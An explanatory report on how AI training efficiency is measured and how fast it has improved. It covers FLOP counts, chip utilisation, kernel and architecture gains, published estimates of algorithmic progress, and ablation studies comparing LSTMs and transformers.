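# Will architecture search and kernel optimisation keep producing large AI capability gains?

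## What counts as an engineering gain and how it is measured

How capable an AI model becomes depends on how much computation its developers use and how effectively they use it. Developers spend money on chips, buildings and power contracts to get more computation. Engineering can produce a more capable model on a fixed budget, whether developers redesign the network, change how it learns, improve the data it learns from, or rewrite the code that runs on the chips.

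Architecture search means automatically trying many network designs to find better ones. Purpose-built algorithms used to do this, and language models now often do it. Kernel optimisation means rewriting the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip so that they run faster. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models write candidate programs and automatic tests select among them, has sped up kernels that Google uses to train its own models. Whether such work will keep producing large capability gains is hard to discuss without defining terms first, because people use the word "efficiency" for several quantities that can change independently.

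### Training, inference and the counting of operations

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when a chatbot plans a trip for someone.

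A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why training is usually counted as 6 FLOP per parameter per token (a word or a piece of one). Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass through the network, and the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about 4 more operations. Inference has no backward pass, so *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing infrastructure, counts 2. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Writing a 1,000-token answer with it takes about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP, some 45 billion times less. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to Bengio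 and colleagues.

Architecture is the design of a network's layers and the connections between them. Most leading models use the transformer, whose attention mechanism picks out the parts of a text that matter most for the word being processed. For language tasks, it replaced the LSTM, which read text one word at a time and updated a memory as it went.

A kernel is a small, low-level program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU or similar chip. Where the architecture includes attention, the kernel sets the order in which the chip fetches the numbers and multiplies them. FlashAttention, a well-known attention kernel, computes the same mathematical function as the code it replaced but is faster because it moves less data in and out of memory.

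Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training run achieves. It equals the tokens processed per second times the FLOP each token needs, divided by the peak. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38–43% on Nvidia's H100 chips, a range that *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses to convert FLOP into chip-hours. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pre-training on a newer Nvidia chip, and 18% on average when slow restarts are included. Much of the shortfall is time that chips spend waiting. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) distinguishes compute-bound work, which is limited by arithmetic speed, from memory-bound work, which is limited by data movement. In memory-bound work, a GPU's activity counters can show it as busy while its utilisation, as defined here, is low.

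### Four sources of improvement

These quantities fit together in one line:

training time = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes 29 days on 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s (roughly an H100), at 40% utilisation. Developers can shorten the run by changing any of these four numbers, and the changes show up in different measurements.

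| Source of improvement | Examples | FLOP needed for a given capability | Time and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More or better chips | A larger cluster, a newer GPU | Unchanged | Less time; cost depends on chip prices |
| Better use of the chips | Faster kernels, better parallelism, lower-precision arithmetic | Unchanged, or nearly | Both fall |
| Better learning algorithms | New architecture, optimiser or training recipe | Falls | Both fall, if utilisation holds up |
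| Better data | Filtering, synthetic text | Falls | The run is cheaper; preparing the data costs extra |

Suppose new kernels raise utilisation in the example from 40% to 50%. The run now takes 23 days and the bill for chip time falls by a fifth, but the FLOP count is still 10^25, so anyone tracking only FLOP would miss the gain. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so raising it from 40% can speed up a run by at most 2.5 times, whereas improvements to learning algorithms have no such simple limit.

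Parallelism, the splitting of one run across many chips, usually lowers utilisation, and engineers try to limit the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the communication overhead of one common scheme at 10–15% with 64 GPUs, and idle time at 15–25% when a model is split into four consecutive stages. Scattering a 512-GPU job at random around a cluster can slow it two- to threefold. Larger models need more splitting, so some of this work only keeps utilisation from falling.

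Lower-precision arithmetic represents each number with fewer bits. This makes computation faster, but the computation loses some of its value, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) cites the degraded quality of models as evidence of this. *LLMQ* (2025), which describes software for training models on consumer GPUs, reports a speed-up of about 50% from 8-bit arithmetic in sufficiently large models. Very small models gain little because matrix multiplications take up too little of their running time. The number of operations doesn't change, and utilisation can fall even as the run gets faster, because the peak speed in the formula depends on the number format. For example, if a run at 40% utilisation switches to a format with twice the peak speed and becomes 1.5 times as fast, its utilisation falls to 30%.

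Better learning algorithms can reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given level of performance. The classic measurement comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less compute. The saving came partly from fewer passes over the training images and partly from fewer FLOP per pass. The figure would have been 30 if AlexNet's makers had stopped training after 62 passes. The size of a gain therefore depends on how wasteful the old method was, which is easy to forget when a developer chooses its own baseline. A saving in FLOP also does not always shorten training by the same proportion. An architecture that halves the FLOP but runs at 30% utilisation, where the old one ran at 40%, cuts training time by only a third.

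Better data is the hardest of the four to isolate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated how fast the compute needed for a given performance had fallen, but acknowledges that its model cannot separate better data from algorithms that make better use of the same data. The paper also mentions FlashAttention beside the transformer as an example of innovation, although a measure based on parameters and tokens cannot capture the time FlashAttention saves. A 2026 essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, suggests that data may account for most of the measured progress. The broader term "software progress" therefore covers the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability, whether from better algorithms or better data, while "algorithmic progress", used strictly, excludes data.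 The essay also says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related costs, and counts of training FLOP do not include that spending.

### Loss and the compute-equivalent gain

To compare how much compute two methods need, researchers have to hold the result constant, and in language model research that result is usually the loss. During pre-training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A token given a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token given one in a hundred adds 4.6. An average loss of 2.0 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

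A lower loss is better, down to a floor, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Ho and colleagues (2024) start from the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants fitted to data. E is the floor, and the other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data, which shrink as N and D grow. Two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way.

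The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match it. If the new method reaches the same loss with half the compute, the gain is 2. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain, so a 10^25 FLOP run with the new method is equivalent to a 2 × 10^25 FLOP run with the old one.

A gain of 2 doubles effective compute but lowers a model's loss only slightly. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" scaling law implies that the part of the loss above its irreducible floor is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, so doubling effective compute removes about a tenth of that part. With a floor of 1.7, a loss of 2.0 becomes 1.97. Forecasters therefore care about gains that compound year after year, since a single doubling rarely makes a large difference.

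The same idea applies to techniques that developers use after pre-training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) looks for cases where a smaller model with an enhancement outperforms a larger model without it. If the larger model took five times as much compute to train and still scores lower on a task, the enhancement has a gain of at least 5 on that task.

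*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function of compute, f(C), rather than the single number used so far. The new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. The gain is scale-invariant if f is constant and scale-dependent if f changes with the size of the run. If it is scale-dependent, a figure from a small experiment may mislead about a large run. The paper estimates gains partly by ablation, which means removing or reverting one component and measuring what it had contributed.

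Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is hard to count as an engineering gain. DistilBERT, an early case that the Epoch AI essay cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. The implied gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the teacher's own compute. Distillation also does not let a developer surpass the best existing model on the same budget, which a true increase in effective compute would.

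Software progress also changes how capable a model trained with a fixed number of FLOP can be. The essay notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with the same amount of training compute. European guidelines nevertheless presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

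### Loss, benchmark scores and usefulness

Across many models, lower loss goes with better performance on many tasks, but the link is loose for any particular task. Loss averages over every token, including many that nobody cares about, and it doesn't account for how people will use the model. Bengio and colleagues describe how models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Changing the prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so the pre-training loss of those models stayed the same.

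Benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or tasks, measure something closer to what users want. Each is useful only for a while, because scores near 0% or 100% cannot separate a good model from a much better one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) observes that most benchmarks reach that point within years or even months. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, on a scale where Epoch AI has set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* page, the statistical fit uses only benchmark scores, not compute or release dates.

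A high index score shows only that a model does well on tests. Developers can tune models to the benchmarks, and some models have been trained on the test questions. An overall score can also hide weakness in the skill a given buyer needs. When Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page reported on 16 September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index at 166, the model was ahead in mathematics but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

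A model's usefulness depends on how well it works in practice, and there the evidence can point the other way. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools were speeding them up, when the tools slowed them by 19% on complex tasks. Those tools are now well out of date, so the figure is no guide to current ones, but the study still shows that users can misjudge whether a tool is helping them.

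### Three questions to keep apart

A forecaster who reads about a new method with a gain of 2 has three questions to answer, and evidence on one may be little help in answering the others.

Whether gains of this kind continue depends on the returns to research, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency doubles once, the returns are 1, and if it quadruples, they are 2.

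The size of the gains matters, because small ones can continue for a long time without adding up to much. Ten successive kernel improvements that each cut the cost of a run by 1% cut it by less than 10% in total.

An engineering gain should change a forecast only if the forecast did not already include it. Similarly, news in financial markets is priced in when a price already reflects it, so only a surprise should move the price. The outlook to 2030 in Bengio and colleagues already includes training methods becoming two to six times more efficient every year, so a year in which efficiency triples gives someone who holds that view no reason to revise it.

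## Estimating how fast training has become more efficient

The training compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year by a factor of between about 2 and about 60, according to published estimates. Nearly all of these estimates are observational, meaning that researchers inferred the rate from the release dates, training compute and performance of existing models. The data are thin because many developers keep their compute figures secret and few tests stay useful long enough to compare models released years apart. Anson Ho reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026 and found error ranges stretching from a factor of 1.1 a year to a factor of 300.

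### Turning a halving time into a yearly factor

Some researchers report a halving time, the number of months in which the required compute falls by half, and others report the factor by which it falls in a year. A halving time of h months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/h). Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate a halving time of 8.4 months for language models between 2012 and 2023, which gives a yearly factor of 2.7. The ends of their 95% confidence interval, 4.5 and 14.3 months, give 6.3 and 1.8. Conversely, a yearly factor of g corresponds to a halving time of 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g months, so compute that falls tenfold each year halves every 3.6 months.

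Differences in the yearly factor compound quickly. If training efficiency improves by a factor of 2.7 a year, it improves about 140-fold over five years. At a factor of 10 a year, it improves 100,000-fold.

Bengio and colleagues give a range of two to six times a year, which comes from a 2024 study and matches the converted interval above. It is probably the same evidence in another form, so a forecaster shouldn't count it as a second estimate.

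### Tracking the least compute that reaches a fixed level

The simplest way to estimate the rate is to choose a capability level, such as a particular benchmark score, and measure how the training compute needed to reach it has fallen. Among the models that have reached that level, the researcher keeps each one that used less compute than all earlier ones, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. The slope of the line is the yearly rate. This method requires only release dates, scores and compute figures, and no assumptions about how compute produces capability.

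The estimate can depend heavily on the accuracy level chosen, as *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2022) shows for image classifiers. The compute required for a classifier's first guess to be right 60% of the time halved every 7.7 months, a factor of 2.9 a year. At 88%, the same procedure gave a halving time of 0.67 months, which would be a factor of about 250,000 a year.

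The best-known application to language models is *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models released between March 2023 and September 2025 with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He then fitted a line at every fifth point on the index. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in compute per year. A weighted average, using weights he chose by judgement, was 57, which he rounds to 60. He expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

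Much of the gap between 16 and 60 comes from a single level. At an index score of 45, six record-setting models appeared within seven months, and the fitted line falls about 30,000-fold a year. Without that level, the weighted average would be about 25 and the median would still be 16. Ho mentions a more extreme case, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, over a year. The median is the safer summary of such data.

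The method is also biased towards finding efficiency gains. The record for least compute can only fall, so the yearly factor can never be below 1, and any model whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated looks like progress.

Another objection came from Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who argued in the comments on Scher's post that the results depended mainly on Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. The developers of both models are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute, which would make the models easy to match with less. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44 and, again, a median of 16. Shah agreed that his claim had been wrong.

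Shah still thinks the figures are too high, because developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks, and because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, shift some compute from training to inference. Scher himself notes that the data omit OpenAI's o1, which has no good public estimate of its training compute. It reached Grok 3's level first, possibly with less compute, so including it could make the slope at that level less steep.

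Shah's and Scher's forecasts were nonetheless close. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Shah predicted that a year later the least training compute needed to reach 65 would be about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, 12.7 times less, and Scher also considered that quite likely.

### Fitting a statistical model to compute, date and performance

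Researchers can also fit an equation relating performance to compute and date across many models at once, then calculate the rate of improvement from the fitted constants. This method uses all the data, including models that set no record, but its accuracy depends on how well the equation describes the relationship.

Ho and colleagues (2024) began with the scaling law described earlier, which links loss to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. They replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the date, so that a model from 2020 gets more out of each parameter and each token than one from 2015. The fit gives one halving time for the parameters needed to reach a given loss and another for the data. Since training compute is about 6ND, the two halving rates add. If the parameters needed halve every 24 months and the data every 12, the compute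 halves every 8, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

They collected more than 400 language models tested on text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, a long-established collection of English text. They had all the data the equation needs for 231 of these models. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by cross-validation, which means fitting each version with one language model left out and checking how well it predicts that model's result. Their preferred version gave an estimate of 8.4 months.

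Several other versions of the model predicted almost as well, and their estimates vary more than the headline interval suggests. Pooling the ten best gives a similar median of 7.8 months, but the interval runs from 1.5 to 17.6 months, equivalent to an efficiency gain of between 1.6 and 256 times a year. The long-run total is also hard to confirm. If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, training became about 22,000 times more efficient, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they don't directly observe a gain of even 10,000 times anywhere in their data.

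The main difficulty is that developers adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time, so a fit cannot easily separate their effects on the loss. By the paper's decomposition, 60–95% of the improvement came from scaling and 5–40% from algorithms.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by a partly different team that Ho also led, deals with this by measuring the effect of compute separately. Ho and colleagues (2025) first gave each model a capability score based on its results across 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

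capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k, they compared models within three families from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), because the four models in each family share one training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model, and among the most capable models of their time b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

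Because k is the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it change the estimate a lot. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a factor of about 4, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a factor of about 20. The paper's full range for the factor is 1 to 50. According to the paper, the Llama 3.1 result is suspicious, but there was no good reason to exclude it. The central estimate rose to 9 when the calculation followed the models with the best software rather than the most capable ones. The essay lists two more calculations from the same paper, which gave 10 and 20.

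Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that a separate model by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker gave an estimate of about 3.6 times a year, with an interval from 2 to 37. These fits generally assume that a software gain is the same at every scale of training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cautions that, if this assumption is false, researchers can no longer use what they know about capability and compute to infer how capability responds to better algorithms.

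### Comparing two models with equal training compute

Ho's essay also derives a yearly rate with much less statistical machinery, from the comparison mentioned earlier between GPT-3, released in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025. Because the two models used about the same training compute, the calculation has only three steps:

1. Look at how MMLU scores rise with pre-training compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models.
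2. Read off how many times GPT-3's compute those models would have needed to reach gpt-oss-20b's score. Call this number M.
3. Spread M over the time between the two releases, t years, by taking M^(1/t).

Here t is about 5.2. If M were 100, the yearly factor would be 100^(1/5.2), or 2.4, and if M were 1,000 it would be 3.8. Ho's estimate of 2 to 5 times a year corresponds to an M between roughly 40 and 4,000. Because the comparison covers five years, a hundredfold uncertainty in M becomes only a 2.5-fold uncertainty in the yearly rate. Scher fitted slopes over a few months, which is too short to reduce errors in this way.

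The comparison could err in either direction. The later GPT models had better software as well as more compute, so their scores rise more steeply with compute than they would from compute alone. That makes M too small and the rate too low. But gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, so it uses extra compute on each answer, and it may have learned from a larger model's outputs. Its training FLOP includes neither that extra compute nor the larger model's, which could make the rate too high.

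### Whitfill's objection

The equation in Ho and colleagues (2024) makes software quality depend only on the date, as if every laboratory in a given year had equally good methods. But some laboratories have better methods than others, and they may also train on the most data. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out how this would distort the estimate.

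He simplified the problem by considering only training data. The estimated rate of progress is then the yearly fall in loss with the amount of data held fixed, divided by β, which measures how strongly loss responds to more data. If the laboratories with the largest datasets also have the best algorithms, part of the gain from their algorithms looks like a gain from more data. The fitted β is then too large, and the estimated rate of progress is too low.

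If the laboratories with the most resources also have the best algorithms, the estimate understates how fast software has progressed. If laboratories with better algorithms buy less data because they need less, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true improvement in data efficiency was 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between dataset size and algorithm quality produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

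He offers one piece of evidence about which case is real. Experiments that held the algorithms fixed gave a β of about 0.37, while the fit in Ho and colleagues (2024) gave about 0.04. Taken at face value, this means the paper overstated the growth rate of efficiency about ninefold. Correcting for that would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years and reduce the yearly factor from 2.7 to about 1.12.

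Ho calls this a potentially devastating rebuttal to his own paper. However, Ho and colleagues (2024) had noticed the low β and attributed it to the scale of the models in their dataset. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and says the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho also argues that different approaches all point to rapid progress, but this is a weak defence because Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate from observational data.

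Experiments provide a better answer, because researchers control how much compute each algorithm gets. Gundlach and colleagues retrained old and new designs, and Ho converts their result into an efficiency gain of 2.23 times a year at 10^23 FLOP. This figure relies on a long extrapolation from small runs, and the gains depend strongly on scale. Even so, it is much closer to 2.7 than to 1.12, so a full ninefold correction is probably too severe.

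### Inference prices, an insider's guess and two summaries

*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and two colleagues, is about inference. As Tadepalli describes it, they tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to limit the influence of changing competition between sellers. After they removed the effect of cheaper hardware, a factor of about 1.3 a year, the price still fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Raw prices have fallen faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the task.

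More efficient inference doesn't always mean more efficient training. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual so that it needs less compute to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold requires ten to a hundred times more training compute.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the yearly improvement at "maybe ~4x/year" in 2025. His guess carries some weight because he can see training runs that outsiders can't, but that also means outsiders can't check it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists his figure alongside the inference result and the halving time of about eight months from Ho and colleagues (2024), and the three look very similar. The similarity is only weak confirmation, because Ho and colleagues' figure is about predicting text, the inference result is about the price of answers, and Amodei's figure is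 a guess.

Ho's own best guess in February 2026 was that training efficiency, including post-training, improves by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He admits that this guess might change from one day to the next. He also doubts it because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a factor of 10 a year implies a roughly millionfold gain between two models with fairly similar designs. He suspects that better data and scale-dependent gains explain the rest of the gain, but isn't sure they are enough.

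The newest figure, Tadepalli's, is much lower at 2.5 times a year. It is a weighted average of existing estimates. Tadepalli wanted to know how much research AI systems could do on a fixed stock of chips, which depends on inference, so he gave half the weight to the inference estimate from *The Price of Progress* and a sixth each to three training estimates. In natural logarithms, the yearly rates are 1.17 for inference, 0.99 from Ho and colleagues (2024), 0.92 from computer vision, and 0.09 for the scale-independent part of what Gundlach and colleagues found. The weighted average is 0.92, and e^0.92 is 2.5. Without the very low last figure, the same weights would give 3.0. Tadepalli's result is therefore a cautious estimate of inference efficiency and doesn't contradict a higher number for training.

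| Source | What it estimates | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmark capability at the frontier | 6 | 1–50 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Training efficiency, mostly pre-training | 3.6 | 2–37 |
| Scher | Catch-up on benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16 (median), 57 (weighted) | 2–200 around his forecast of 20 |
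| Epoch AI essay | GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b on MMLU | – | 2–5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP | 2.2 | – |
| *The Price of Progress* | Inference, open-weight models | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 |
| Amodei | Guess | 4 | – |
| Epoch AI essay | Ho's best guess for all training | 10 | 2–50 |
| Tadepalli | Pooled estimate, half of it inference | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

### Why the estimates disagree

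Much of the spread arises because researchers are measuring different things. Scher measures catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls once some model has reached it. A forecaster of the most capable models needs to know how much further better methods will take a developer who already has the largest computers. Catching up is usually easier, because followers know the goal is attainable, can copy public methods, and can train on the leading model's outputs. A regulator who wants to know when smaller developers will reach today's capabilities should therefore look at figures like 16 a year. Multiplying the leading laboratories' effective compute by 16 every year would probably overstate their progress badly.

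Estimates also depend on how performance is measured. Ho and colleagues (2024) measured how well models predict ordinary text, which leaves out most of what developers have worked on since 2023, such as mathematical reasoning and programming. Benchmark scores reflect those improvements, so estimates based on them tend to be higher. But scores also rise when developers work specifically on doing well on benchmarks. Ho thinks this should make forecasters only slightly more sceptical of estimates that show fast progress, because models do carry some of their improvement over to other tasks.

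Distillation especially inflates catch-up figures, because the larger model's training compute isn't counted. Ho and colleagues (2025) removed models they knew were distilled, while Scher kept them. Distillation can't fully explain the high estimates, since Ho and colleagues still estimated a factor of 6 a year without those models. But developers don't always disclose what they trained on, so some distilled models may have remained in the data.

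Post-training is the least understood part. According to figures Ho collected, a single technique has usually improved results as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would have, and early reasoning models gained the equivalent of roughly 10 times more compute on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Those are one-off gains, and nobody has a reliable yearly rate. Anthropic has used an informal estimate of 3 times a year in its safety policy, without giving its reasoning.

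Post-training can bias an estimate in either direction. Measures based on pre-training loss leave out the gains from post-training, so they understate total progress. Benchmark scores include those gains, but developers publish little about how much compute post-training uses. If the compute estimate for a recent reasoning model omits a large part of that compute, the model looks more efficient than it is, and the estimated rate of progress is too high.

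## Tracing the gains to particular innovations

The efficiency gains of the past decade could have come from a steady stream of small discoveries or from two or three large ones. Forecasters need to know which, because a steady stream is much safer to extrapolate than a rare breakthrough. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues (2024) had estimated, which they date to 2012–2023, by training models with and without the main innovations of the period.

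Most of the gain that can be explained came from two changes. Developers replaced the LSTM with the transformer and later corrected how they divided compute between model size and data. Both changes matter far more in large training runs than in small ones.

### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. They swapped one modern component at a time for an older one and retuned the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which every version could reach.

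| Change | What the component does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each block of a layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | Turns errors into parameter changes | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Tracks the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Applies a non-linear function inside each layer | 1.17 |
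| RMSNorm instead of layer norm | Normalises with less arithmetic | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Changes the learning rate during training | under 1.05 |

None of these changes halves the compute a model needs, and their combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains in the table. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, to approximate the original 2017 transformer, the separate gains multiplied to 3.55x, but the measured difference was only 1.33x. For the full change from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7x, but the measured gain was 7.9x.

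Their explanation is that the parts of a design suit one another. An old component may do unusually badly in a modern network, just as a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. An ablation therefore measures some of this mismatch along with the value of the new part. If a developer lists ten improvements of 1.2x each, the combined gain is probably well short of 1.2^10, or 6.2x.

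Even the small-scale numbers depend on how one analyses the training runs. The figure of 1.33 comes from fitting lines through many runs, while comparing individual training curves gives 2.7. Published comparisons suggest that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, add at most another factor of 2. After allowing for other innovations they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales, which leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

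### Why the transformer's advantage grows

They next trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to about 20 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. For each design they took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, subtracted an irreducible floor of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the rest:

- LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- 2017-style transformer: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)
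- modern transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The exponent determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows. It is almost the same for the two transformers, so six years of refinements barely changed how well the design scales. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller. By these fits, the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM rises from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to about 25 at a loss of 4.4.

A little algebra shows why different exponents make a gain grow. Suppose the reducible loss, the part above the floor, is aC^(−α) for the old method and bC^(−β) for the new one. (These exponents apply to compute, unlike the α and β in the scaling law for parameters and data.) If the gain is f, the new method needs only C/f to match the old method's result with C:

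aC^(−α) = b(C/f)^(−β)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, C cancels and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain rises with C and has no upper limit within the formula. For the LSTM and the 2017-style transformer, the constants give f(C) = 0.0008 × C^0.247, so the gain roughly triples each time compute grows a hundredfold.

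| LSTM's training compute (FLOP) | Gain | Transformer compute for the same loss (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7 | 1.4 × 10^15 |
| 10^18 | 23 | 4.4 × 10^16 |
| 10^20 | 70 | 1.4 × 10^18 |
| 10^22 | 220 | 4.6 × 10^19 |
| 10^24 | 680 | 1.5 × 10^21 |

Here C is the LSTM's budget. If C is instead the transformer's budget, and the gain is measured by how much compute an LSTM would need to match it, the gain is (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1), which is larger. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the gain is about 230 if that is the LSTM's budget and about 1,400 if it is the transformer's. Both figures are correct, so anyone quoting a scale-dependent gain should specify which model's budget it refers to. The paper's totals fit the transformer's budget.

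A laboratory that adopted the transformer in 2017 and never improved its methods again would still appear to gain efficiency when measured against the LSTM, as long as its training compute kept growing. If compute grew 4.2-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for leading models, the laboratory's measured efficiency would rise by a factor of 4.2^0.328, or 1.6, every year. By 2023 it would seem to have become about 17 times more efficient, although it would have made no progress relative to the 2017 transformer.

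This may be part of what Ho and colleagues (2024) measured, because their equation assumes that efficiency depends on the date, not the scale of training. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay by Steven Byrnes, doubts that this misled them, arguing that their data include models of different sizes from the same years, so the fit should have shown no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones with equal compute. The argument would be stronger if size and date varied independently, but the commenter concedes that they rise together in these data.

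### Dividing compute between model size and data

The other large change concerned a choice every developer has to make. Training compute is about 6ND, so a fixed budget can pay for a large model trained on little text or a smaller one trained on more. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for the best split in 2020:

N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27

With ten times the compute, a developer who follows this rule makes the model 5.4 times larger but uses only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and training text should grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2. Later researchers traced the earlier rule's error to small test models, parameters left out of the count, and a warm-up period at the start of training that was the same length for every run.

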